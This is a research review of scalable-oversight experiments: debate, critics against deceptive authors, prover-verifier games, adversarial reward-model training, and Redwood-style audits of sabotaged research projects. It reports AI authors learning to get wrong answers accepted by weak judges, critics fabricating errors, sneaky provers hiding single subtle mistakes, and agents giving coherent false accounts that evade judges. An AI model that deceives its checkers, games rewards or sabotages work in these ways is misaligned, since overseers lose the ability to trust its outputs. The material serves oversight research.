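Michael and colleagues (2023), Khan and colleagues (2024) and Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) all found that when a single adviser had to defend the wrong answer half the time, judges were less accurate than with a debate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), which reviews these experiments, adds that human judges often erred because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. Making an adviser defend an answer it doesn't believe is roughly the right test for a deceptive author, though it would be an unfair test of an honest adviser.

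How much debate helped depended on what the judge could see. In the experiments by Khan and colleagues, the debaters had read a story that the judge hadn't, and debate helped because it brought out passages from the story. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues also tried mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge had all the information, and found smaller gains. Code review is more like the second case, because the critic can see the whole program and the difficulty is noticing what is wrong.

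Two experiments from 2026 used much stronger models in that setting. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested five pairs of a stronger and a weaker model. The stronger model wrote an answer and, in a separate role, criticised it. The weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. The table shows what each model could solve alone, and how much the judge's score rose compared with consultancy. The score averages how well the judge did on correct and on incorrect answers, so a judge can't do well by approving everything.

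| Author and critic | Judge | Author solves | Judge solves | Change in judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 points |

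The first two pairs worked on puzzles with coloured grids and the other three on programming problems. The third pair's gain shrank to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt, and the last two results are too small to distinguish from no effect.

The judge benefited from debate despite a wide gap in ability. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only one puzzle in eight, but it could check a specific criticism of a proposed solution. In the three pairs where debate helped, the rate at which judges approved wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. Nearly all the benefit came from the first critique rather than from further argument between author and critic.

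In the two pairs that didn't benefit, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges also checked less for themselves. gpt-oss-20B did some checking of its own in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. Adding a strong critic to help a weak reviewer might just lead the reviewer to do less work.

The authors in this experiment were trying to answer correctly, so their errors were honest mistakes. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) instead had one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defend a false claim about a little-known technology and another defend the truth. They recruited people with no expertise in the subject, about half of whom began with a false belief about it.

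People chose the true claim 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% of the time after. With a single adviser that was wrong half the time, their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. Debate helped, but people choosing between two options were still wrong in more than 40% of cases.

Debate had mixed effects on AI judges' accuracy. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, no better than chance. The larger models already answered most questions correctly without debate, so it had less room to help them than it had with people, but that doesn't explain Gemma's drop.

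Carro and colleagues also tried panels of AI judges, about half of which they had instructed to start from a false belief. Increasing the number of judges from three to seven did not significantly change accuracy. When the judges were copies of one model, discussion tended to favor the majority view, and outnumbered judges gave way more often when they were right than when they were wrong. But in panels of seven judges drawn from several models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%.

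An older study found that the weaker judge benefited more from debate, in which it heard a second side. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen-2.5-7B as judges of claims about Covid and climate change. A single adviser helped both judges when it was right but badly misled them when it was wrong. Debate helped less but was safer, especially for Qwen. Together with the Gemma results, this suggests that debate can protect a weak judge from a dishonest adviser in some settings, but not reliably.

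### When the author trains against a weak judge

In these experiments the author had no chance to learn what its judge would accept. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) gave it that chance by training a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class to solve mathematics problems and rewarding it whenever a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, accepted its answer. The judge stayed fixed during training. The author started slightly below the judge's level at the task and soon overtook it.

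When the judge worked alone, its approval of the answers kept rising even after the answers began to get worse. Nobody had told the author to deceive, but it was rewarded when its answers were accepted, and it found ways to get wrong ones accepted. The developers could see this only because they had the correct answers, which they had kept out of the training.

They then added a critic, the same model as the author in another role, and rewarded it when the judge rejected an answer. The judge stayed accurate for much longer. The author's best accuracy on new problems was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the reward came from the correct answers. The critic therefore recovered about 45% of the accuracy lost by using the weak judge. More usefully, the author's accuracy stayed near its peak as training went on, so a developer without the correct answers wouldn't have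 to guess when to stop.

To test a larger gap, Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. The author learned more quickly to mislead it. A single critique protected this judge less than it had the stronger one, but letting the author reply to the critique brought the final accuracy almost back to the earlier level. Extra rounds had made no difference with the stronger judge or in the experiment with the five pairs, so they may be worthwhile mainly when the judge is very weak.

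The critic also learned to mislead the judge. In early trials it won almost every time, whether or not the answer was correct, until the researchers limited the length of its critiques. Against the weakened judge, it often made up errors. Kenton and colleagues expect such training to produce this behavior by default unless developers restrict the players. A weak judge needs protection from the critic as well as from the author, but limiting the length of critiques may also keep an honest critic from explaining a subtle flaw.

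### Are stronger models' deceptions harder to spot?

In Backdoor Code, working backdoors from stronger models were no harder to catch. *FormalJudge* (2026) reports that a different kind of deception was harder to catch when it came from stronger models. It tested four sizes of the Qwen-2.5 model, from 7 billion to 72 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Each size served both as an agent carrying out tasks and as a judge of whether agents had been deceptive. Each judge saw 200 deceptive and 200 honest records from every size of agent.

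The judges' accuracy dropped substantially as the agents got larger, and small judges did worse than large ones. Having the judge reason step by step didn't consistently help, because the larger agents' false accounts were coherent.

The results may differ from those in Backdoor Code because the judges had to examine different things. A backdoor has to be somewhere in the program, where a guard can look for it, but a false account of completed work may contain no visible flaw. A more capable agent's account is also likely to be more consistent. This explanation is a guess, since the two studies also used different models and measures.

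*FormalJudge* got much better results by giving the judge less to decide. The model only extracted individual facts from the record, and an ordinary logic program determined whether they amounted to a violation. This way, even the smallest judge was more accurate at judging the largest agents than any of the models working alone. Someone has to define violations in advance, so the method suits checks of known rules better than open-ended review.

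*Did you lie?* (2026) tested several lie detectors on models instructed to deceive, and every detector tended to perform better on more capable models. But on models *trained* to deceive, all the detectors except a judge model did much worse. One detector had an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.93 on models instructed to keep a particular secret, but was much less accurate on models trained to keep the same secret.

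That also weakens the encouraging results from Backdoor Code, since Engels and colleagues instructed their models to deceive too. They would have preferred to train the models to deceive, but couldn't do so with many of the commercial models in their study.

The judge model in *Did you lie?* could read the other model's reasoning, and nobody had told that model to disguise it. OpenAI's *Safety overview*, published with the release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, reported that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. However, the evidence came largely from tests in which OpenAI had instructed the model to evade monitoring.

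## Does training a critic against a deceptive author make it harder to fool?

When Kenton and colleagues trained an author against a fixed judge, the author learned to get wrong answers accepted. One remedy is to train the judge on those wrong answers and then let the author try again. Kirchner and colleagues did this at OpenAI with grade-school mathematics, in what they call a prover-verifier game. Over several rounds their critic became harder to fool, but the author's wrong solutions seem to have become harder for people to spot.

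### One round of the game

The prover is the author, a large language model, and the verifier is the critic, usually a much smaller one. The verifier reads a problem and a solution and returns a single score for how likely the solution is to be correct. It doesn't write comments, so the game trains detection, not identification.

Kirchner and colleagues took a public set of word problems, added 100,000 more that ChatGPT had generated, and split them so that author and critic never trained on the same problem. Every problem has a known answer, which an ordinary program compares with the answer in the solution. A round goes as follows:

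1. The author writes solutions to the critic's half of the problems. In the first round, the wrong ones are honest mistakes.
2. The critic sees pairs of solutions to the same problem and learns to score correct ones above incorrect ones. Its training maximises log σ(score of the right one − score of the wrong one), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t).
3. The critic stays fixed while the author trains against it by reinforcement learning. The author's instructions give it one of two roles. In the "helpful" role it earns reward for correct solutions that the critic scores highly, and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect ones that the critic scores highly.
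4. The author's new solutions, right and wrong, go into the critic's training data. Both models then return to their starting state, and the next round begins.

The reward that worked best compares each solution with others the author wrote for the same problem in the same role. For example, if the critic scores four of these solutions 3, 1, 0 and −2, their average score is 0.5.

| Solution | Score | Distance from average | Reward in helpful role | Reward in sneaky role |
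|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 3 | +2.5 | −2.5 | +2.5 |
| Right | 1 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Wrong | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Right | −2 | −2.5 | −1 | −1 |

Solutions that score below average lose one point whether they are right or wrong, so the author has to be convincing in both roles.

The two roles correspond to the two properties the researchers want, which they call completeness and soundness. Completeness means that the helpful author solves every problem correctly and the critic accepts all of its solutions. Soundness means that the critic rejects every wrong solution that any author of the same class could write, where a class might be models of a certain size, design and training. The helpful role pushes the author towards correct solutions that the critic can recognise. The sneaky role supplies wrong solutions that the critic currently accepts, so that the critic can learn to reject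 them.

### What the theorem guarantees

Kirchner and colleagues prove that, in an idealised version of the game, the critic and the helpful author have both properties exactly when they form part of a Stackelberg equilibrium. In this equilibrium, the critic commits to a strategy first and the other players respond as well as they can.

To prove soundness, note that a critic that judged every solution correctly would have zero loss, so the critic must also have zero loss at equilibrium. It therefore correctly judges every solution the two authors actually write. If it would give some other wrong solution a score above zero, the sneaky author could get a higher reward by writing that one instead, which can't be true at equilibrium. Completeness follows similarly, because a helpful author with a wrong solution would get a higher reward by switching to a right one.

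Real language models don't meet the theorem's assumptions. The theorem lets an author be any fixed rule that assigns a solution to each problem, so a sneaky author will find any wrong solution that the critic would accept. A language model can represent only some of these rules, its output varies at random, and training explores only a small part of what it could write. The proof also requires a critic that is able to judge perfectly, which is hard for a small model. Training two neural networks in turn is also not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium.

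One of the theorem's conditions is that a solution that fits the author's role must always earn more than one that doesn't. Even the reward in the table breaks this condition. In the sneaky role, the right solution with a score of 1 loses half a point, while the wrong one, which fits the role, loses a whole point with a score of 0. Kirchner and colleagues used this reward because a version closer to the theory trained less well.

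In theory, the critic is sound if the sneaky author can find nothing better to write, but in practice the author may not have searched well enough. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) describes training as ending when the sneaky author can no longer convince the critic, which could likewise mean either that the critic is sound or that the author searched poorly.

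### How much harder the critic was to fool

Both models came from the GPT-4 family, but in the main experiment the critic was pre-trained with about a thousandth of the author's compute. In each of the early rounds, the author in its sneaky role eventually produced wrong solutions that scored as highly as the correct ones from its helpful role, but this took more training steps as the rounds went on.

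That could have been a side effect of using one model for both roles. So Kirchner and colleagues trained new attackers only for the sneaky role and tested them against the critics from each of five rounds. They tried three rules for rewarding the attackers, two of which differed from the rule used in the critic's training. Under two rules, an attack counted as successful when 95% of the attacker's solutions were wrong and those wrong solutions scored as highly as the helpful author's correct ones. Under the third, which rewarded only the critic's approval, an attack counted as successful when the attacker's accuracy fell below 20%.

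Critics from later rounds generally took longer to fool. After the first round, none of the attacks beat a critic with a hundredth of the author's compute, at least within 8,000 training steps. Two of the three kinds of attack could still beat a critic with a thousandth of the author's compute until the last of the five rounds. Later critics were also better at picking a correct solution from a set in which half were wrong.

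The critic held up against some attackers it hadn't trained on. But those attackers used similar models and the same kind of problem, and Kirchner and colleagues call their attacks "far from complete".

They also found that such training can fail if helpful and sneaky solutions differ in style, because the critic can learn to recognise the style without learning to check the mathematics. To test for this, they trained a very small model to guess which role had written a solution. Its AUROC was close to 1 by the end of the first round, meaning the roles were easy to tell apart, but stayed near 0.5, or chance, in the last round. Under the reward closer to the theory, the roles remained easy to tell apart throughout, and the critic didn't consistently become harder to fool.

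*TraceForge* (2026) reports a related failure in a different task, where a critic had to distinguish one model family's genuine reasoning from another model's imitations. A critic smaller than the imitator learned shortcuts within a few hundred training steps. It still scored well on examples held back from training, so an ordinary test would not have exposed the problem. The researchers concluded that their critic had to be at least as large as the imitator.

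Kirchner and colleagues got nearly the opposite result. Critics with between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the author's compute behaved similarly, while one with a ten-thousandth made training unstable. A critic with the same compute as the author did not become more robust over the rounds. The researchers suspect that an author very similar to its critic can predict the critic's mistakes, which is the selection argument again. This failure matters because it is the equal-capability case, but it is weak evidence. The researchers tuned the mix of old and new solutions only for the critic with a thousandth of the compute, and they say that poor settings may explain the result. A critic can also fail to improve because it was hard to fool from the start.

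In a variant without roles, the author earned reward only for the critic's approval, as in much ordinary training. The critics generally became harder for such authors to fool, but when Kirchner and colleagues tested them against sneaky attackers, robustness increased only in some cases. Training a critic against such an author is therefore not a reliable substitute for training it against a deceptive one.

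### What happened to the people checking

Early sneaky solutions often contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones tended to be sound except in one place. When GPT-4 rated small portions of each solution, the average rating rose over the rounds but the lowest rating stayed very low, so GPT-4 could still find the flaw.

In one late example, two flatmates have 1,150 square feet to paint, and a gallon of paint covers 400. The solution sets out each step properly but gives 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so the flatmates buy four gallons when three would be enough. Another late solution that the critic scored highly has a less subtle error, because it depends on November having 11 days.

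To measure whether people could check the helpful solutions, OpenAI had 75 contractors judge solutions in 45 seconds each, without a calculator or scratch paper. They made 15,983 judgments on a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions. Their accuracy and speed improved over the rounds. By the end, people could check the helpful author's solutions about as well as the untrained model's, even though the helpful author solved far more problems.

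The evidence on sneaky solutions is much weaker. It comes from an earlier pilot with 10 contractors and a one-minute limit, in which accuracy fell from round to round. The contractors saw the rounds in order over about a month, so tiredness could explain some of the fall, though practice could also have made it look smaller. Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot "potentially flawed", but they report the result in their abstract without that warning.

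If the result is right, it complicates the case for this kind of training, because a person often checks what the critic accepts. Suppose an early critic accepts 40 of 100 deceptive solutions and a person catches 80% of those, so 8 get past both. A later critic accepts only 10. If the person catches 50% of those, 5 get past both, but if the person catches only 10%, 9 do, and the whole system is slightly worse even though the critic is better. Kirchner and colleagues didn't measure how many deceptive solutions get past both, since their contractors saw the solutions without the critic's scores.

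The researchers suggest that the sneaky author could supply planted flaws for training critics that write comments, much as CriticGPT learned from bugs that contractors planted. The developer would then have to manage a model trained to deceive. In this experiment, the sneaky and helpful authors were the same model with different instructions.

### The cost of a checkable answer

The author trained only to get the right answer was the most accurate, but its solutions were the least readable. It began to solve each problem in several ways, and its later solutions were largely unintelligible even when the answer was right. OpenAI reports that people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when checking these solutions as when checking less optimised ones.

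The prover-verifier game kept the solutions readable but achieved only half the accuracy gain. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) report it as 60% accuracy instead of 80%.

Kirchner and colleagues suggested using one model to solve the problem and another to turn the working into a clear explanation. Kim and Lee built such a system, first training a solver only to get correct answers and then freezing it. A second model, the translator, rewrote the solver's working for the critic. In its faithful role it had to keep the solver's answer, and in its sneaky role it had to argue convincingly for a wrong one. Kim and Lee gave the sneaky translator the correct answer so that it could avoid arguing for it.

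This required a different definition of completeness, in which the critic must accept correct solutions but the author no longer has to solve every problem. The faithful translator had to keep the solver's answer even when that answer was wrong, but it then lost reward for making the answer convincing. Kim and Lee proved that equilibria of this game correspond to translators that keep the solver's answer and critics that are complete and sound. Their theorem assumes much the same idealised players as the original.

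They tested the method on school mathematics with a solver and translator based on Llama-2-7b-chat, and a critic based on the smaller Qwen2-1.5B.

| Author | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so almost no accuracy was lost. The 22.3% figure probably overstates the method's benefit, because Kim and Lee stopped their version of the ordinary game after four rounds and its author model could not reason before writing its solution. They say the lack of reasoning may have been another main cause of its low accuracy.

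They did not test whether people found the explanations easier to check, and their own example gives reason for doubt. A library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and the question asks for the total. After eight rounds, the faithful translator calculates 3 × 42 = 126 and then gives the answer as 168. The sneaky translator writes nearly the same steps and answers 126. The faithful version is shorter than it was before training, but it leaves out the addition, 42 + 126, which shows why 168 is right and 126 is wrong.

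The critic became harder to fool between the first two rounds, since the sneaky translator needed more steps to succeed. But Kim and Lee report no attacks by separately trained deceivers. Separating the roles also doesn't help much if the solver is deceptive. A faithful translator keeps the solver's answer even when it is deliberately wrong, and the translator's explanation doesn't have to match how the solver reached that answer.

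### A critic and a deceiver of the same size

In *SPC*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a critic and a sneaky author that both started as copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The author rewrote one correct step in a mathematical solution as an incorrect one. The critic then wrote a short analysis and judged the step. The winner got a reward of +1, and the loser got −1.

The researchers checked that each rewritten step was harmful by having another model finish the solution several times from both the original step and the rewritten one. They kept the pair only if the original led to the right answer at least 75% of the time and the rewritten step never did. People didn't have to label each new step, but the problems still needed known answers, and both models had first learned from steps that people had labelled.

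After one round of training, the critic caught 86.8% of the harmful steps from an updated version of the author that it hadn't trained against, compared with 67.5% for the original critic. Some of that gain may have come from flagging more steps in general, as results on human-labeled steps in ordinary solutions suggest.

| Critic | PRM800K: errors caught | PRM800K: false alarms | DeltaBench: errors caught | DeltaBench: false alarms |
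|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 74.2% | 32.2% | 64.0% | 54.1% |
| After one round | 86.1% | 40.6% | 49.3% | 31.6% |
| After two rounds | 76.9% | 25.2% | 52.8% | 31.8% |

PRM800K and DeltaBench are sets of mathematical solutions with labelled steps. DeltaBench contains long reasoning of a kind the critic hadn't seen in training. Chen and colleagues correctly report that average accuracy rose on both, but on DeltaBench the critic caught fewer errors than before. The average rose there because false alarms fell even more. A developer worried about sabotage could be worse off with fewer false alarms but more missed errors.

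The results of training also depended on how evenly matched the author and critic were. By the second round, the updated author fooled the updated critic only 13.2% of the time. Adding data from their games lowered the critic's accuracy on a third set, ProcessBench, from 76.8% to 72.0%. Using data from games between the updated author and the original critic, which the author fooled 32.5% of the time, instead raised accuracy to 77.7%. A critic may have little left to learn from an author that rarely fools it, even if other deceivers still could.

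The critic improved even though it was the same size as the deceptive author. The main tests used ordinary errors, so they show that practice on planted flaws can help a critic catch honest mistakes, but not how well it would do against a deceiver with a different origin.

### Training without an answer key

Many tasks have no known answer to check against, so Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, used two critics instead. Both were reward models, which score answers to general requests. The researchers trained an attacker to write answers that the target critic rated above average and the second critic rated very low, reasoning that such disagreement usually means the answer is bad.

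Human judges confirmed that the attack had produced a worse answer with a higher score in 100% of cases for one leading reward model, 83% for another and 79% for a third. The third had 340 billion parameters, while the attacker started from a model with 8 billion, so the critic's greater size gave it little protection from an author that could train against it. Many of the winning answers were not subtle, and some contained stretches of gibberish.

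Bukharin and colleagues then added about 1,000 of these answers to the training data for a smaller reward model and retrained it from scratch. After two rounds, the same attack no longer worked. Ordinary authors, which weren't trained to deceive, kept improving for two to three times as many steps against the new critic as against a conventional one, but they still eventually found ways to exploit it. The retrained critic did about as well as before on a standard test. The whole process took three times as much computing. Adding more than about 1,000 of the deceptive answers made the resulting authors worse, perhaps because the answers were too alike.

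The method can find a flaw only if the two critics disagree about it. If both rate the same bad answer highly, the attacker is not rewarded for writing it, and the target never learns to reject it. Models from different companies often make the same errors, so the method could miss many flaws.

*SafeReview* (2026) also needs no answer key, but it only trains a reviewer to resist hidden instructions. It alternates between training an AI reviewer of scientific papers and training an attacker that inserts such instructions to raise the score. Nobody has to know how good the paper is, because the reviewer should give the same review with or without the insertion. The researchers found that a reviewer trained on one fixed set of attacks was brittle when an attacker targeted its remaining weaknesses. Their method doesn't teach the reviewer to notice false research.

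A critic can also become outdated when the author isn't hostile. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) retrains a critic each time its author changes, because advice that helped an earlier version may be useless to a later one. That critic is rewarded for helping the author revise, so its training gives it no practice with an author that tries to mislead it.

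### Flaws that training doesn't find

Even when the correct answers are known, they may be the wrong thing to check. The program in the prover-verifier game compares only final answers, so it marks a solution correct even if bad reasoning reached the right answer by luck. Tests could serve as the known answers in code review, but code with a backdoor can pass every ordinary test. The developer would then label it correct and train the critic to accept it.

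Kirchner and colleagues hope that a critic trained on problems with known answers might also work on problems without them. They didn't test this, and they trained on only one set of school problems. They expect the method to be less useful where collecting any reliable answers is too difficult or expensive.

How often a deceiver succeeds in tests also depends heavily on how hard it has tried. In a test from *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the right answers to difficult science questions but argued for wrong ones, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 judged. Haiku, which had no special training for this, accepted the wrong answer in 12 of 198 cases (6.1%). When Sonnet was also told that the judge was a smaller model and instructed to keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted 18 of 198 (9.1%), a difference that could be due to chance. The paper warns that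 testing two fixed strategies reveals little about an author that adapts. The attackers that Bukharin and colleagues trained succeeded about ten times as often, though against a different kind of critic.

Kirchner and colleagues mainly measure how many training steps an attacker needs to fool the critic, which partly accounts for the attacker's effort. This measure is useful to a developer whose author starts out honest but might drift into deception during training, because a critic that takes longer to fool gives the developer more time to notice. It is less useful if the author has already learned to deceive from other data or against other critics, because such an author might need no further training.

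## Can AI auditors catch sabotage in a whole research project?

Unlike a school mathematics problem, a new research project has no known answer to check against. It also gives a saboteur more places to interfere, from the choice of experiments to the wording of the final report. Shenoy and colleagues tested whether auditors could catch sabotage in this setting, using a human expert as a stand-in for a capable deceptive model. Human auditors did little better than guessing. The best AI auditors probably did better, but they also missed most of the planted flaws.

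### Honest and sabotaged versions of the same projects

The organisers, at the AI safety group Redwood Research, chose ten open questions about AI safety, each small enough to answer within two weeks. One question was whether telling a model to adopt another model's identity changes how it behaves. A single researcher first answered every question as well as possible, then started again on nine of them, trying to reach a wrong main conclusion without getting caught. Three of the nine have two sabotaged versions, so the study had 10 honest records and 12 sabotaged ones.

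The sabotaged records contained 33 planted flaws. Shenoy and colleagues classed 17 as major, meaning the main conclusion would stay badly distorted unless someone fixed them. The other 16 were minor, such as ones that wasted part of the budget or weakened a secondary result. Three AI models checked whether the sabotage had worked by comparing each sabotaged report with its honest counterpart and rating the difference from 0 to 10. The average ratings ranged from 5.3 to 8.9. A 6 meant the report's practical recommendation or the strength of its conclusion had changed, and an 8 meant much of the main answer had reversed or lost its support.

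The saboteur already knew the honest result, had practised on the same task, and had unlimited time to think, all advantages that a deceptive model might lack. But the rules required sabotage on every project the researcher repeated, even when there was no subtle way to do it. A deceptive model could do honest work on those projects and wait for a better opportunity.

Twenty-five people with varying experience of machine learning did 104 audits, between three and six for each record. They had 90 minutes of active work for each audit. After each half hour, they estimated the probability of sabotage and made five guesses at specific flaws, each with a proposed fix.

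The auditors worked under generous conditions. They could use AI agents, rerun the researcher's code and pay for new experiments without a spending limit, and the clock could stop while the agents and experiments ran. Nearly all of them also received two audits of the record by Claude Opus 4.8. After auditors finished each audit, the organisers told them whether the project had been sabotaged and how, so they could learn the saboteur's habits.

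### What the human auditors found

The auditors gave sabotaged records a median 54% probability of sabotage, and honest ones 40%. Their AUROC was 0.59 (95% interval 0.37 to 0.77), where 0.5 is guessing. Answering 50% every time would have given a slightly smaller average squared error (0.250) than the auditors' 0.264. The AUROC rose from 0.51 after 30 minutes to 0.59 after 90, but that rise could easily be due to chance.

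Auditors did even worse at naming the flaws. They had 155 chances to name a planted flaw, counting each flaw once for every auditor who examined the record containing it. They fully named 27 (17%), partly named 14 (9%) and missed 114 (74%). In 32 of the 55 audits of sabotaged records, the auditor didn't name any major flaw, even partly. Sixteen of the 33 flaws were missed by every human auditor, and only two were fully named by most of the people who had the chance.

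Auditors couldn't tell which of their guesses were correct, so a correct guess wasn't always very useful. They gave a confidence level for 259 guesses about sabotaged records, and 64 of those guesses matched a planted flaw. The median confidence was 30% for the guesses that matched and 20% for the rest. Some of the unmatched guesses may have described real bugs that nobody had planted, but Shenoy and colleagues would have had to rerun the projects to find out.

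Worse sabotage wasn't noticeably easier to spot. The correlation between how much a report's conclusions had changed and how suspicious people were of it was only 0.10. Twelve records are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but a developer can't assume that auditors will catch the cases that matter most.

Shenoy and colleagues think people with more experience of AI safety research might do significantly better. They found no clear benefit from experience or practice in their data, but only 15 participants with a relevant score reported their experience, and few people completed many audits.

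### A flaw that a later test exposed

One project tested whether a model could predict how fine-tuning (further training on a chosen set of examples) would change another model's behavior, without anyone running that training. In the honest version, a model trained to make these predictions had an error of 0.238, compared with 0.462 for an untrained model given the same information in its prompt. In the sabotaged report, the trained model won only 35.1% of comparisons with the untrained one and made better predictions for just 3 of 48 fine-tuned models.

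This version had three major flaws. The learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes a model, was much too low. The other two flaws concerned which behaviors the predictor had to learn about and how the researcher scored its predictions.

Late in the project, the saboteur tested different learning rates, expecting a small increase to make no visible difference. Instead, performance improved noticeably, and the result stayed in the record. All five human auditors fully identified the learning rate as a flaw within their first 30 minutes, although one described it less precisely in the final report. In the next hour, none of them identified either of the other two major flaws, which were in the scoring and the choice of behaviors. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 each identified the scoring flaw, but no human or AI auditor identified the flaw in the choice of behaviors.

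The learning-rate test was evidence against the report's conclusion. If a higher setting gave better results, the researcher had no good reason to stop there and conclude that training didn't help. An auditor could see this without knowing how the project should have been designed. No such test exposed the other two flaws, so to catch them an auditor would have had to think of an experiment the researcher hadn't run and judge that its results would have been different.

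Finding the first flaw may also have given auditors a satisfying explanation for the poor result, though the study didn't test this. A developer who followed their advice would raise the learning rate, repeat the project and probably still get a misleading answer. The developer might trust the new answer more because the project had been audited.

### Honest projects can contain errors too

The honest projects may also contain mistakes, because Shenoy and colleagues deliberately didn't require the researcher to validate them fully. They wanted the records to resemble ordinary research by someone working quickly, which can include bugs, dead ends and debatable choices. They generally think the honest projects reached the right conclusions, but no independent check confirmed this.

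An auditor who found a flaw therefore also had to decide whether it changed the main conclusion and whether the researcher had introduced it on purpose. People often choose poor learning rates by accident, so finding one isn't enough to show sabotage.

Auditors put the probability of sabotage at 50% or higher in 30 of 55 audits of sabotaged records and 17 of 49 audits of honest ones. Suppose each such rating counted as an alarm and 1 in 100 projects contained sabotage. At the same rates, 10,000 projects would produce about 55 correct alarms and 3,435 false ones, so only 1.6% of alarms would be correct. A different threshold hardly helps.

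| Probability that triggers an alarm | Sabotaged records flagged | Honest records flagged | Correct alarms if 1 in 100 projects is sabotaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 45 of 55 | 36 of 49 | 1.1% |
| 50% | 30 of 55 | 17 of 49 | 1.6% |
| 70% | 12 of 55 | 10 of 49 | 1.1% |

The AI auditors gave a probability of sabotage of 90% or more in only two audits, both of sabotaged records. A 90% threshold would therefore have missed 53 of the 55 sabotaged cases. It would have raised no false alarms in the 49 audits of honest records, but with so few audits, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 6%.

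The 1.6% is only an illustration, because the organisers had told auditors to expect sabotage half the time. People who expected it in 1 project out of 100 would probably raise fewer alarms and might also catch less sabotage.

A project's history, as well as its final state, could provide evidence of intent. One set of instructions directed the AI auditors to check whether a suspect change had appeared only after an unfavourable result. The records didn't include the researcher's thoughts or conversations with coding assistants. A developer auditing a model might also have the model's written reasoning, which could make intent easier to establish if that reasoning were honest.

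### AI auditors working alone

Shenoy and colleagues also had nine AI models each audit every record twice without human help, using a different procedure each time.

In one procedure, four copies of the model searched for flaws in different ways. One designed its own version of the experiment before reading the researcher's code, then compared the two designs. Another listed the tests a careful researcher would have run and checked which were missing. A fifth copy discarded any finding that wouldn't change the main conclusion. In the other procedure, seven copies each named the part of the project they would most want to rerun, and further copies examined the two or three best suggestions in depth.

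The table compares the human auditors with the three AI auditors that named the most flaws. Scores in the last column include half credit for partly named flaws.

| Auditor | AUROC | Flaws fully named | Score with half credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with AI help | 0.59 | 17.4% | 21.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.73 | 31.8% | 37.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.74 | 25.8% | 32.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.65 | 27.3% | 31.8% |

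The differences between the models and people are uncertain because there were only ten projects. Fable 5.1 fully named 14.4 percentage points more flaws than people did, with a 95% interval from 6.0 points fewer to 33.9 points more. Its AUROC was 0.14 higher, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.33. The intervals for Astra and Sol also include zero. The evidence that the models beat people is stronger for naming flaws than for telling sabotaged projects from honest ones. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the ten projects, each of the three models beat people on the half-credit score in at least 94% of the samples.

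The people and the models also worked under different conditions. Only the people could run experiments, learn from feedback and consult another auditor's report, but Fable 5.1 and Astra were newer than any AI the people could use. The researchers had developed the AI auditors' instructions on the first four projects, which might have inflated the models' scores. With those projects excluded, the models still did better than people, with an AUROC of 0.79 for Fable 5.1 and 0.75 for Astra, compared with 0.51 for people.

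AI auditors might do better if they could run experiments too. In the fine-tuning project, a rerun with a higher learning rate would have tested one suspicion. But the human auditors could run experiments and still did poorly, so this may not help much unless the auditor already suspects the right thing.

Human auditors gained little from the AI audits they were given. A single audit by Opus 4.8 scored 27.9% on major flaws and 20.3% on minor ones, while people who had two of these audits scored 25.2% and 18.4%. Taking the better of the two audits for each flaw gives 38.2% on major flaws, so the human auditors left some correct diagnoses out of their final reports. This is partly because a person could submit only five guesses, while two AI audits could offer ten. Only 21 of the auditors' 93 responses about which tools had been useful mentioned the AI audits.

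The contractors who worked with CriticGPT improved its reviews by removing false complaints. These auditors seem to have removed correct complaints too, perhaps because a flaw in an experiment's design is harder to confirm than a bug in a short program.

More capable models were better auditors. Across the nine models, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index correlated at 0.84 with the half-credit identification score and at 0.59 with AUROC. The first correlation stays between 0.82 and 0.89 if any one model is left out. But all nine models came from OpenAI or Anthropic and covered a narrow range of ability.

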